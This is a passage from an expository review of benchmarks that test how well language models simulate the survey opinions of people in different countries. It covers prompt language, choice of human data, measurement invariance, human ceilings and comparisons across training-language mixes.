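### What narrowed the gaps

Jian and colleagues tried four ways of improving the simulations. The first was to prompt eight of the models in Chinese, Arabic or Spanish for countries where people mainly speak those languages. This generally raised accuracy, but not for the Llama 3 models in Arabic or the smallest Qwen model in Spanish. For four models, accuracy across 27 countries, including English-speaking ones, stayed as even as before or became more even. For the other four, it became less even because some language groups gained more than others.

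The prompt's language can have a large effect on a model's answers. When asked to choose between freedom and security, Qwen2.5-72B gave a 100% probability to freedom with an English prompt and 79.2% to security with an Arabic one. In comparison, 70% of Americans chose freedom and 90% of people in Jordan chose security. The researchers picked this example because the two countries differ sharply, so it does not represent the average gain.

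Adding information worked more consistently. The prompt included the group's real answers to three related survey questions, such as how important religion was to them. When the researchers selected those questions by matching words, GLM-4-9B's mean accuracy rose from 0.739 to 0.768 and its coefficient fell from 0.049 to 0.026. However, the selection method mattered. When Qwen2.5-7B expanded the target question in its own words and used the result to find related ones, its coefficient rose from 0.045 to 0.072. The method also requires survey answers from the group itself, so it cannot be used for countries without survey data.

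Training on more text in a language had a smaller effect. The researchers compared Llama 2 with versions that other developers had trained further on Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Serbian, Thai or Turkish. Average accuracy improved for all six languages, but the Arabic version's accuracy rose 3.4% for Morocco and 0.9% for Egypt and fell 1.2% for Jordan. A benchmark with only one Arabic-speaking country could have shown either a gain or a loss, depending on the country.

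Preference training did not consistently help. The researchers trained five models with two methods, using preferences from either people or a GPT model. Mistral's mean accuracy fell from 0.627 to between 0.533 and 0.579, depending on the version. Human preferences usually preserved accuracy better than GPT preferences did, but they did not reliably make it more equal. The preference data were general rather than cultural, so training on preferences collected in each country might still help.

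### Are evenly divided countries easier to predict?

Some of the inequality may come from the scoring. Suppose a model knows nothing about either country and predicts an even split between trusting one's family completely and every other answer. Its accuracy would be 0.99 for the United States, where the real split is about 60 to 40, but 0.79 for Iraq, where it is 95 to 5. Most of the gap between the two countries in GLM-4-9B's predictions would appear even if the model had no cultural knowledge.

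Divided countries can also be harder to match. A model that puts all its probability on one answer will match a nearly unanimous country well if it picks the right one, but it cannot match a divided country whichever answer it picks. Whether divided countries are easier therefore depends on how a model spreads its probability across the answers.

Jian and colleagues tested a related idea, that a country's internal diversity affects how easy it is to simulate. They found no consistent relationship, with a median correlation of 0.13 across the nine models. But they measured diversity by how much demographic groups within a country differ from each other. A country where every group splits 50 to 50 would count as having no diversity, so the test leaves open the question about evenly spread answers.

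Jackson and Medvedev's results suggest another advantage for divided countries. Where citizens disagree more, the national average tends to be closer to the world average, although the association is weak, so a model that gave roughly the world's average answer everywhere would score slightly better in those countries. To separate such advantages from cultural knowledge, a benchmark could publish the scores that an even split of answers and the world average would get in each country, alongside the model's score.

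### What nationality leaves out

Any list of countries is open to the objection that nationality is a crude stand-in for culture. A model may even score well by treating every Indonesian as the average Indonesian, which is close to stereotyping.

Values do vary more within countries than between them, as Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, note from earlier research. A rough calculation gives an idea of the proportions. In the surveys that Khan and colleagues used, national averages had a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. If individuals within a country have a standard deviation of 0.3, which is plausible for a question with four options, the share of all variation that lies between countries is

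0.114² / (0.114² + 0.3²) = 0.13

About 13% of the variation would then be between countries and the rest within them. When choosing between freedom and security, 70% of Americans but only 10% of Jordanians chose freedom. Even with this gap, only about 38% of the variation is between the two countries, assuming both groups are the same size.

Country can still be the most informative single attribute. Jian and colleagues compared groups that differed in only one attribute and found an average divergence of 0.478 between countries, compared with 0.288 for education, 0.281 for income, 0.272 for age and 0.214 for gender. These figures look too large for the formula above, which puts Americans and Iraqis only 0.14 apart on trusting their family, even though their answers are very different. The researchers may have used the square root of the divergence, and small groups add noise. Even so, the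 order is evidence that a model would learn more from nationality alone than from any one of the other four attributes.

Testing subgroups properly requires much larger samples. With n people, the 95% margin of error for a share near 50% is 1.96 × √(0.25/n). This is about 3 percentage points for 1,200 people, a common sample size in the World Values Survey, and about 30 points for 11 people, the smallest group that Jian and colleagues allowed. Measuring each of 20 subgroups as precisely as a whole country would take 24,000 interviews.

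A benchmark could test subgroups in a few countries with large regional, religious or linguistic differences, and use national samples elsewhere. With 400 people in each subgroup, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. In the other countries, the benchmark should compare whole response distributions, so that a model loses points for giving every Jordanian the majority view.

### What breadth costs

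Every choice multiplies the number of queries. A benchmark with 40 countries, 2 cues, 100 questions, 10 wordings and 15 models needs

40 × 2 × 100 × 10 × 15 = 1,200,000

queries, if each one asks for a full response distribution. Each extra country adds 30,000. If the models instead answer as individuals, and researchers collect 100 replies to estimate each distribution, the total rises to 120 million.

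Researchers could use all ten wordings for 25 questions and only three for the other 75. This would reduce the number of prompts for each combination of country, cue and model from 1,000 to 475, for a total of 570,000 queries. The 25 questions would still show how much each model's answers depend on wording.

Human work is harder to reduce. New surveys of 1,200 people in each of 40 countries would require 48,000 interviews, as well as translators and local reviewers. Using existing surveys avoids most of that expense, but the benchmark will have the same gaps. When money is limited, a first survey in a region with no data may be worth more than a survey in a twelfth European country.

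### One score from many countries

A single overall score requires deciding how much weight to give each country. The table shows the accuracy of three hypothetical models in countries with 300 million, 80 million and 20 million people.

| | 300 million | 80 million | 20 million | Mean of countries | Weighted by population | Worst-served country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model R | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
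| Model S | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Model T | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Model T has the highest mean accuracy across countries, model R has the highest population-weighted mean, and model S has the highest accuracy in its worst-served country. Weighting by population estimates accuracy for a randomly chosen resident, but the ranking then depends mostly on a few large countries. An ordinary mean gives every country equal weight, so a region with many small countries can dominate the result.

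Averaging over questions can hide an even greater imbalance. *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, takes 78% of its items from North American content. Models did worst on Africa and Asia, but those regions barely affected the overall score.

Averaging scores within each region before averaging across regions reduces this problem. Suppose a model scores 0.85 in 12 European countries and 0.65 in eight countries from four other regions. Its mean across all 20 countries is 0.77, but giving the five regions equal weight lowers it to 0.69. Benchmark designers should fix the regions before testing, since different boundaries would change the result.

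The score for the worst-served country draws attention to failures that a mean can hide, but it is sensitive to noise. If a model's true accuracy were 0.80 in all 40 countries and each estimate had a standard error of 0.02, the lowest estimate would typically be about 0.76. Averaging the lowest-scoring tenth of countries would be steadier if researchers used half of the questions to identify those countries and the other half to score them.

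## Which human data to compare models with

A model can score low for a country because of its own errors or because of flaws in the human data. If a survey of Jordan reached mostly students, or translation changed a question's meaning, a model that described Jordanians accurately would still lose points. Benchmark designers therefore need human data (answers, judgments or documented norms) that they trust enough to grade models against.

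### Four sources

| Source | Reach | Who supplies the answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value surveys | Almost 100 countries in the World Values Survey | Nationally representative samples | Old, widely published results |
| Experiments in several countries | 15 countries for the populist news study | A few hundred people per country | Few countries and one topic each |
| Norms compiled by experts | 75 countries in NormAd | Community members and specialists | No record of how many people agree |
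| Panels recruited for the purpose | From a few countries to 90 societies | Volunteers, students or paid workers | Often unrepresentative |

The World Values Survey began in 1981. According to Voxdash, a data site, it has interviewed nearly 400,000 people, and the countries it has surveyed contain almost 90% of the world's population. No single wave covers all of these countries. The European Values Study includes many of the same questions in Europe, and the two organisations have collected data together since 2017. The Pew Research Center's international surveys focus more on current politics. Regional barometers, such as Afrobarometer, whose ninth round included 39 countries, cover local concerns in more detail, but questions written for one region have no answers from elsewhere to compare with.

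Licences also limit the choice. Hu and colleagues wanted data for SimBench that they could redistribute, which ruled out the Asian Barometer, the Global Preferences Survey and the Demographic and Health Surveys. They left out the World Risk Poll because they could not get its question wording, and the Many Labs psychology experiments because the conditions were too complex. Only 8 of the 20 datasets they kept used representative samples.

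Expert guides such as the Cultural Atlas can show in which direction an answer should change between countries, but not by how much. Researchers can ask a panel recruited for their study any question, including whether a model's advice suits them, but the panel may not represent its country's population. For example, many participants in Eriksson and colleagues' study of everyday norms were students.

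### What experiments add

Kwok and colleagues preferred the populist news experiment to the World Values Survey and Pew's surveys partly because it measured reactions to a stimulus. A model's training data may say many times that Swedes are secular, but it probably doesn't include how Swedes respond to a particular article about purchasing power. The experiment also assigned articles at random, so researchers can attribute differences between groups of readers to the articles.

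The scores for GPT-3.5 make little use of this advantage. The regression estimates a single effect of blaming politicians across all 15 countries. Its country terms capture differences in how strongly people agreed overall, but not in how they reacted to the blame. Testing whether the model adapts to differences in these reactions would require a separate effect for each country.

Measuring how an effect differs between countries takes more participants than measuring how average answers differ. Suppose two countries have 600 participants each, and answers have a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the difference between the countries' averages is √(1/600 + 1/600) = 0.058. Now suppose that in each country 300 people read one article and 300 read another. The standard error of the article's effect in one country is √(1/300 + 1/300) = 0.082, and the standard error of the difference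 between the two countries' effects is √(4/300) = 0.115. This is twice the 0.058 for the difference between averages, so matching that precision would take four times as many people.

Surveys are therefore better for comparing many countries. Experiments are more useful in a smaller set of countries, to check whether a model can predict reactions it has not read about.

### Old answers and leaked answers

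The World Values Survey Association's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2021 Dataset* (2021) contains answers that are now five to nine years old. If support for a policy rose from 40% in 2012 to 50% in 2020 and kept rising at the same pace, it would reach 57.5% in 2026. A model that correctly gave that figure would be scored as 7.5 points too high against the 2020 survey. Putting the survey year in the prompt makes the comparison fairer, but the benchmark then tests what a model knows about 2020, and users want advice for today.

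The results may also be in the models' training data. Hu and colleagues think this risk is small for SimBench. Most of their raw data are in statistical files that ordinary web scrapers cannot read as text, and a model would have to combine individual answers into a distribution for a group such as women in Slovakia. Even on American opinion questions, which are the most likely to appear in training text, the best models scored only about 60 out of 100. Scores also rose consistently with model size.

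These arguments make it unlikely that a model has memorised all the survey data, but it could still have memorised some of it. Survey organisations publish national percentages in reports, and newspapers repeat them, so a model can learn them without seeing the raw files. A model that scores 60 may have remembered some of the answers. Larger models also tend to memorise more, so memorisation could explain better scores from larger models. The risk is even greater for expert norms, because a web page that explains a custom also contains the answer to the test question.

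### When the same answer means different things

Even new, private data can mislead if people in two countries understand a question differently. If one country's translation uses a word for "friend" that includes acquaintances, people there will report more friends even if they are no more sociable.

People may also differ in their response style, which is how they use an answer scale regardless of the question. Some people agree with most statements, and others avoid or prefer the ends of the scale. Suppose people in countries A and B hold the same views on whether adult children should live near their parents, with 60% leaning towards agreement, 20% neutral and 20% leaning against. Of those with an opinion, a quarter choose the "strongly" option in A, compared with three quarters in B.

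| | Strongly disagree (1) | Disagree (2) | Neutral (3) | Agree (4) | Strongly agree (5) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 5% | 15% | 20% | 45% | 15% | 3.5 |
| Country B | 15% | 5% | 20% | 15% | 45% | 3.7 |

Country B appears more devoted to family because its mean is higher and three times as many people strongly agree. The total variation distance between the two countries is 0.40. A model that predicted A's distribution for both countries would score badly in B, even though it had judged people's views correctly.

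Merging the two "agree" options and the two "disagree" options reduces the distance to zero, but it would also hide any real difference in how strongly people feel. To tell habit from conviction, researchers can ask about unrelated subjects such as tea, films and the weather. If people in B choose the ends of the scale for all of them, habit is the more likely explanation. Reversing the statement exposes a habit of agreeing with everything, but it would not help here because people in B would reject the reversed version just as strongly.

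### The dispute over value scales

When researchers combine several questions into one value score, they can test whether the questions work alike in different countries. This property is called measurement invariance. A common model of a person's answer x to question j in country c is

x = τ<sub>jc</sub> + λ<sub>jc</sub>η + ε

Here η is the person's position on the value, such as religiosity, and λ is how strongly the answer depends on it. The intercept τ is the expected answer when η is zero, and ε is everything else. Configural invariance requires the same questions to reflect the same value in every country. Metric invariance also requires equal λ, and scalar invariance equal τ as well. With equal λ, the difference between the average answers in countries A and B is

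(τ<sub>jA</sub> − τ<sub>jB</sub>) + λ<sub>j</sub>(η̄<sub>A</sub> − η̄<sub>B</sub>)

The first bracket does not depend on the value and disappears only if the intercepts are equal. *Analyzing Observed Composite Differences Across Groups* found that unequal intercepts substantially change the gap between group averages, while unequal λ has only a small effect.

Alemán and Woods applied such tests in 2016 to World Values Survey data from 1981 to 2014, including both axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. They concluded that the scores were mostly not comparable except among a few rich Western societies. But Sokolov (2018) points out in *The Index of Emancipative Values* that their analysis covered only four of Welzel's ten cultural zones, and that three of those four were represented by a single country each.

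Sokolov tested a 12-question index in all ten zones, covering personal autonomy, gender equality, sexual and reproductive choice, and people's say in decisions. The index failed even configural invariance. In every zone, at least one question had a weak or reversed relation to the value it was meant to measure. Only the three questions on homosexuality, abortion and divorce formed a scale that passed in all the countries, under a less strict test. Some models refuse to answer questions on homosexuality and abortion, which makes this scale awkward to use in benchmarks.

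Welzel and Inglehart reject the standard itself in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016). They argue that researchers should judge a scale by its links to things outside the survey. Individuals' answers to questions about emancipative values may not be consistent with one another, yet a country's average can still be strongly related to outcomes such as democracy. In *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), a reply on a critic's blog, Welzel complains that tests of internal coherence lead scholars to discard scales with strong links of this kind.

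Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Non-invariance?* that tests can also fail for arithmetical reasons. Suppose 98% of a country says yes to one question and 50% says yes to another. The correlation between the two answers cannot exceed 0.14, because hardly anyone says no to the first. In a country where both figures are 50%, it could reach 1. The questions would then seem to be related differently in the two countries, even if everyone understood them the same way.

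In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) reply that statistical methods for ordered response options can handle answers that pile up at one end. They also object that checking a scale against outside variables already assumes that its scores are comparable. The simulations in *The mismeasure of comparability* support the second point. When countries used a scale differently, its correlation with an outside measure could be too high or too low, depending on the direction of the bias. For example, if people in democracies preferred the top of the scale, their scores would correlate with democracy whatever the questions were about.

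Researchers still disagree about whether invariance is necessary. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, defend the arithmetical point with a mathematical proof. *The mismeasure of culture* argues that invariance standards grew out of concern for fairness when selecting individuals, and rarely suit comparisons between societies. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, takes the middle position that invariance is valuable but not strictly necessary.

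Meuleman and colleagues' objection is a good reason not to treat a correlation with democracy as proof that a scale works. But a benchmark does not always need invariance. If the task is to predict how many Jordanians will choose "strongly agree", the surveyed share is the right answer, even if response style affects it. Invariance matters when a benchmark combines questions into a value score, or treats a difference in answers as a reason to give people different advice. Designers can score questions separately and combine them only where they pass an invariance test. The editorial *Comparative political science and measurement invariance* (2022) sets the minimum for comparing averages at two questions with equal loadings (λ) and equal intercepts across groups.

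### The human ceiling

Even a perfect model would not match a survey exactly, because a different sample from the same country would give slightly different answers. The human ceiling is the score researchers get when they use one sample to predict another from the same population. To estimate it from a single survey, they can split the respondents at random, use one half's answers to predict the other's, and score the prediction with the benchmark's own formula. Averaging over many splits gives a stable figure.

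The halves are smaller than the full sample, so this method exaggerates the noise. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. If two halves are a distance d apart on average, two full-sized samples would be about d/√2 apart. A model whose output matched the population's shares exactly would be only about d/2 from the full sample.

The table applies SimBench's formula, with a maximum of 1 instead of 100, to a single question that splits the population 60 to 40. Predicting an even split would be off by 10 percentage points.

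| Respondents | One half predicts the other | One full sample predicts another | Exact population shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| 300 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

With 1,200 respondents, for example, the two halves of the sample differ by 2.3 points on average, so the score is 1 − 2.3/10 = 0.77. Small samples lower the ceiling a lot on closely divided questions. SimBench accepts groups of 300 people from its large surveys and groups of 100 from several other datasets.

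How good a model's score of 0.40 is therefore depends on what it is compared with. Compared with the maximum of 1.00, it is 40% of the possible score, and the gap is 0.60. Compared with a ceiling of 0.70, the score a second sample of people would get, it is 57% (0.40/0.70), and the gap is only 0.30. If the ceiling were 0.70 in one country and near 1.00 in another, a model that scored 0.40 in both would have done better in the first relative to the ceiling, but the raw scores would not show this.

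A model can beat this ceiling because a sample of people has sampling error, which a model that matched the population exactly would avoid. The table's last column gives the stricter limit.

Splitting a sample also misses errors that both halves share. Wang compared random halves of the European Social Survey and found that they agreed almost perfectly, but respondents in both halves had answered the same translations in the same year. Where two organisations have surveyed the same country, comparing their results would capture more of the uncertainty. Interviewers often survey several people in one neighbourhood, so researchers should keep neighbours in the same half. Otherwise the halves will be too alike and the ceiling too high.

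### Reactions to red tape

Measuring emotions through facial expressions avoids answer scales. *Cross-Cultural Simulation of Citizen Emotional Responses to Bureaucratic Red Tape* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares models with experiments in Germany, Hong Kong and Beijing, each with 120 to 150 participants. In the scenario, participants learn that they will be paid double. One group gets the extra money at once, while others face a long delay or extra paperwork. Software inferred their emotions from webcam recordings.

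Germans reacted most strongly, mainly with anger, frustration and confusion. People in Beijing reacted moderately, mainly with fear, surprise and anger. People in Hong Kong showed no clear reaction.

Four models estimated the probability of each emotion. In one condition, they received an English prompt with no persona. In the other, they received a prompt in the language of the original experiment, a detailed local persona and scores on Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. Ni and colleagues divided the number of emotions in both the model's and the people's top three by the number of different emotions across the two lists. One shared emotion gives 1/5 = 0.20, and two give 2/4 = 0.50. The table shows averages over repeated runs.

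| Model | Germany, no persona | Germany, persona | Mainland China, no persona | Mainland China, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

No model put fear among its top three emotions for mainland China. GPT-4o scored perfectly for Germany, but it scored just as well when nothing in the prompt pointed to Germany, because its default reaction happened to match the German one. Its perfect score is therefore not evidence of adaptation.

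A second score counted how many emotions differed reliably between the red-tape group and the other group. For Hong Kong, the best result was no reliable differences, and Gemini with a persona achieved it. But Gemini also showed no reliable differences for Germany, where people reacted most. For mainland China, the target was the midpoint between the models' own average results for Germany and Hong Kong, so the mainland China score does not compare models with people.

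Ni and colleagues relied on these measures because they had only summary results from the human experiments. Open data would have let them compare whole distributions. In the published example prompt for Hong Kong, the persona has the same six culture scores as the mainland one and applies for a passport in Beijing. If the other Hong Kong prompts were similar, the study hardly tested adaptation to Hong Kong.

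The paper treats the recordings as ground truth because they avoid the biases of self-report. But people can be annoyed without showing it, and cultures differ in how much emotion they expect people to show. The calm faces in Hong Kong could mean patience or restraint.

### Norms for expressing emotion

In *Expressing Social Emotions*, Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026) studied such norms directly. Their human data came from 598 European Americans and Latin Americans, who rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they would express various emotions in four everyday situations. The emotions included engaging ones, such as friendliness and guilt, which connect people to others, and disengaging ones, such as pride and anger, which assert the individual. Latin Americans said they would express engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones, and European Americans said the reverse.

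When six models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, answered as people from the United States, Mexico and Chile, they expressed engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones for every persona. This matches the Latin American pattern and is the opposite of the European American one. In most value surveys, models do best on rich Western countries, but that advantage may not extend to emotional behaviour.

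This contrast is also fairly safe from response styles. If Latin Americans tended to give high ratings to everything, the habit would raise their scores for both kinds of emotion and cancel out when researchers subtract one score from the other. It would not cancel out in the study's finding that Latin Americans are more expressive overall.

The models' answers were again too uniform. Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured this by the effective number of answer options,

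N<sub>eff</sub> = exp(−Σ p<sub>i</sub> ln p<sub>i</sub>)

where p<sub>i</sub> is the share of answers at point *i* on the scale. It is 6 if all six points are equally common and 1 if every answer is the same. People averaged 4.94 in the United States and 5.26 in Mexico and Chile. The models averaged 2.79, 3.30 and 3.23. The models' ratings also correlated more closely with each other (0.72) than with people's (0.47). Raising the temperature made only two models' answers significantly more varied and did not consistently improve the match with people.

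In the main test, the Mexican and Chilean personas answered in Spanish and the American one in English. When all of them answered in English, the match improved for all six models. Bhattacharyya and colleagues infer that models encode knowledge of Latin American culture better in English. But Spanish may shift a model's answers for every persona, as in Sakai and colleagues' study of depression. The changes fit this explanation, since they all occurred in comparisons between the two groups.

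The main problem remained when models were asked to choose which of two emotions they would express more strongly. Five of the six still favoured engaging emotions for European Americans, and only Gemini switched to the human pattern.

### What new data could settle

A new study could recruit about 1,200 people in each of ten countries, with at least two countries for each major language, and keep the answers private until researchers had tested the models. Half of the questions would come from the World Values Survey. The other half would be new questions on the same topics, chosen in a pilot so that countries differed on them about as much as on the survey's questions. If models predicted the new answers much less well than the published ones, the likely reason would be that they had memorised the published results. The repeated questions would also show how far opinions had moved since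 the survey's last wave.

A few questions on unrelated subjects would measure each country's preference for extreme answers. Before the main survey, some respondents would explain in their own words what each question meant to them. *Comparative political science and measurement invariance* recommends this step because a statistical test alone cannot show that people understood a question the same way.

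The survey could end with a small experiment on red tape, in which half of the participants learn that their payment will be late. Participants would report their feelings privately, and a webcam would record the faces of those who agreed. If people in Hong Kong reported annoyance but did not show it, researchers would know that the recordings measure restraint as well as emotion. With 600 people in each group, the difference between two countries' reactions would have a standard error of about 0.08 standard deviations, so the experiment could detect only fairly large differences.

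Keeping the data private prevents outsiders from checking scores. The organisers could publish a random half of the questions with their answers and keep the other half hidden for testing. They would need to replace the hidden half every few years, because opinions change and answers leak.

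## How to compare models trained on different mixes of languages

Good human data can show how closely each model matches a population, but not why one model matches it better than another. One obvious explanation is the training language mix, which is the proportions of languages in the text a model learned from. If a model trained mostly on English matches Egyptians less closely than one trained on a lot of Arabic, the Arabic may have made the difference. But the two models probably also differ in size, post-training and developer. Developers also often keep the mix secret.

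Training a model for a country doesn't guarantee that it will do well there. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), a paper on cultural prompting, describes attempts to pretrain models for Sweden and Japan as having had limited results. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) compared models developed for particular countries with global ones and found that GPT-4o matched or beat the national models. On questions about Thailand, a Thai version of Llama 3 scored below two models of similar size from outside Thailand. The Thai training may have added little knowledge of the country, or Llama 3 may have had less than the other models to begin with. Chen and colleagues also had trouble separating the possible causes of the scores when they tested French models on questions like those in MSQA. They described their results as evidence of a trend,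 not a controlled experiment, because the models differed in architecture, data and training objectives.

### Serving people well and adapting well

Someone choosing a model for a service in Egypt needs to know which one gives Egyptians the best answers, and the raw score measures this. A researcher studying adaptation wants to know how well each model uses what it has learned, which requires adjusting the score for the model's starting point. For questions about one country, that starting point could be the model's score without a cue that names the country.

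| | Without the cue | With the cue | Gain from the cue | Share of remaining gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 20/60 = 33% |
| Model B | 55% | 65% | 10 points | 10/45 = 22% |

Model B gives better answers whether or not users name their country, so the service should choose it. Even if every user named their country, B would lead by five points. But naming the country improves model A's answers more. B had less room to improve, but A's gain is also larger when each model's gain is divided by the room it had.

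Model A may gain more from the cue without being more adaptable. Model B may already assume this country by default, so the cue adds little information. For another country, B's default would be wrong, and B might gain more than A. The questions that B still gets wrong may also be harder than those A gets wrong, so closing the same share of the gap may take more knowledge. A benchmark therefore needs to average the gain over several countries, including some that none of the models assumes by default.

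### When an adjustment removes too much

Researchers can also adjust for how well a model handles a language. The next example has two models answering in Swahili.

| | Neutral questions | Questions about Tanzania | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 80% | 70% | −10 points |
| Model D | 50% | 45% | −5 points |

Model D has the better adjusted score because its accuracy drops less when the questions are about Tanzania. Yet a Tanzanian who used it would get a wrong answer more than half the time. The adjusted score can help a developer find out whether a model lacks Swahili or knowledge of Tanzania, but it doesn't show which model a Tanzanian should use.

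Adjusting for language ability can also understate the total effect of extra training text. Extra Swahili text, for example, may both teach a model facts about Tanzania and help it understand questions in Swahili. Comparing models with the same level of Swahili leaves out the second benefit.

This happens with real models too. Zhang and colleagues, who used neutral questions to correct for comprehension, also examined five models adapted to Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic. The table compares each of two of these models with the average of general-purpose models in the same language. The figures are local-language performance minus English performance, in log-odds.

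| | Neutral questions | Cultural questions | Adjusted (cultural minus neutral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General models, Persian | −0.89 | −0.04 | +0.85 |
| PersianMind | −0.55 | +0.14 | +0.69 |
| General models, Greek | −0.77 | −0.26 | +0.51 |
| Krikri-8B (Greek) | −0.44 | +0.39 | +0.83 |

PersianMind's scores in Persian, relative to its scores in English, are better than the general models' on both kinds of question. Its adjusted score is lower only because this advantage is larger on the neutral questions. Krikri gains on all three measures. Zhang and colleagues infer that adaptation added cultural knowledge in Greek and Polish, but mainly improved language ability in Persian and Arabic.

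That inference is tentative. Each score is relative to the model's own English, so a model whose English got worse during adaptation would also appear to improve. And the comparison is with an average of other models, not the model that developers started from.

Human ratings also require a choice between raw and adjusted scores. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) points out that people's preferences between responses mix agreement on values with other qualities of the response, such as fluency. Ratings therefore suit a raw score, since users care about fluency too, but they are a poor measure of cultural adaptation alone.

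### Does better language ability bring closer alignment?

*Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) tests whether models that handle a language better also align more closely with its speakers. It covers English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese, and uses two families of models. Google's Gemma 2 models have 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o are successive commercial releases.

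The only cultural cue was the language of the prompt. Each prompt asked the model to imagine a researcher interviewing ten representative citizens about a topic, and to summarise what they said. The 35 topics, which included divorce, the death penalty and confidence in the press, came from the joint data of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled each imagined opinion as for, against or neither. The researchers sent 300 prompts for each combination of model and language, and got between 111 and 299 usable responses per combination.

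Alignment here is the rank correlation between the model's and the population's support for each topic, which is high if both put the topics in a similar order from least to most supported. A high correlation shows that the model's opinions are close to the population's, but it is weak evidence that the model has adapted to that population. Countries' own support scores mostly correlate with each other at 0.7 to 0.95, so a model could match Danes fairly well just by reproducing opinions that are common in many countries.

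For language ability, they averaged each model's scores on three or four existing tests per language, such as a test of Danish idioms and the Brazilian bar exam. They then fitted a mixed-effects regression, which can be written as

alignment = α<sub>model</sub> + β<sub>1</sub> × consistency + β<sub>family, language</sub> × ability + error

Here α<sub>model</sub> is a separate intercept for each model, which accounts for several results coming from the same model. Consistency is the correlation between a model's support scores across repeated answers on the same topics. The last coefficient is the relation between ability and alignment, estimated separately for each family in each language.

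| | English | Portuguese | Danish | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | positive | positive | positive | positive |
| OpenAI | 0.11 (p = 0.04) | 0.089 (p = 0.10) | 0.009 (p = 0.89) | −0.19 (p = 0.004) |

All four Gemma coefficients are statistically significant. Among the OpenAI models, those with greater language ability aligned more closely in English and less closely in Dutch. The other two results could be due to chance. Rystrøm and colleagues conclude that better language ability does not automatically bring closer alignment.

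The result is a useful warning, but each coefficient is based on only three models. In Danish, the OpenAI models' published ability scores average between 67% and 74%, compared with 30% to 66% for the Gemma models. The narrow OpenAI range makes it hard to detect any relation in that family. In Dutch, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o have almost the same ability score, so the negative coefficient depends largely on how those two compare with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

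Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that ability may improve alignment only up to a certain level. Their data fit this idea but are not enough to test it. Every OpenAI model has a higher ability score than every Gemma model in both Danish and Portuguese, so the difference between the two families could come from ability or from something else about them. The Gemma models also differ in training as well as size, since the two smaller ones were distilled from a more capable model, while the largest had ordinary pretraining.

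### Why consistency predicts alignment

The researchers call consistency (coefficient 0.62) a stronger predictor of alignment than language ability (0.11). But a coefficient's size depends on the units of measurement, so these two numbers don't settle which predictor is stronger. The link with consistency was still far too strong to be due to chance.

Part of that link is arithmetical. Random noise in a model's answers lowers their correlation with any population's answers, even if the model's underlying tendencies stay the same. If the human data contain no noise,

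observed correlation = true correlation × √consistency

If the true correlation is 0.5, a model with a consistency of 0.3 would have an observed correlation of 0.27. Raising its consistency to 0.6 would increase the observed correlation to 0.39, even though the model's underlying views would be no closer to the population's. It therefore makes sense to include consistency in the regression, but the coefficient does not show that training a model to be more consistent would improve its cultural alignment. Noise from prompt wording, which critics of value surveys have measured, also lowers the observed correlation, so noisier models will look less aligned than they are.

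Rystrøm and colleagues also checked whether each model matched people in the United States better than people in countries where the prompt's language is native. Five of the six models did so in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. This comparison is closer to a test of adaptation because it compares the same answers with two populations. But the results don't show that the training mix caused the pattern, because the model families also differ in other aspects of how their developers built them.

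### Comparing models by country of origin

When the mix of training languages is unknown, some researchers use the developer's country as a proxy. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) had five American and five Chinese models answer Hofstede's 24-question survey as an average person from each of 20 countries. They repeated this in each of the countries' 20 main languages.

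The models gave middling answers for almost every country, which made countries with middling values look well understood. To correct for this, the researchers proposed an adjusted score called the deviation ratio. If G<sub>d</sub> is a country's real score on cultural dimension *d*, and Ḡ<sub>d</sub> is the average of all countries on that dimension, then

deviation ratio = (⅙ Σ<sub>d</sub> |G<sub>d</sub> − Ḡ<sub>d</sub>|) / average error of the model

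If a country is 20 points from the average and a model's error for it is 10 points, the ratio is 2. A model that gave the all-country average for every country would always get a ratio of 1, because its error would equal each country's distance from that average.

The United States had a ratio of 1.99. The only other countries above 1 were Germany, at 1.13, and Japan, India and Spain, at 1.02 or 1.03. China's ratio was 0.87, and Bangladesh had the lowest, 0.59. For 15 of the 20 countries, the models therefore did worse on average than if they had ignored the country and always given the same answers.

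GLM-4, a Chinese model with only 9 billion parameters, ranked first on both the ratio and the plain error, but six of the other models ranked differently on the two measures. The ratio's numerator is the same for every model, so both measures always rank the models in the same order within one country. The rankings can differ only after averaging across countries, because the ratio gives more weight to accurate answers about unusual countries.

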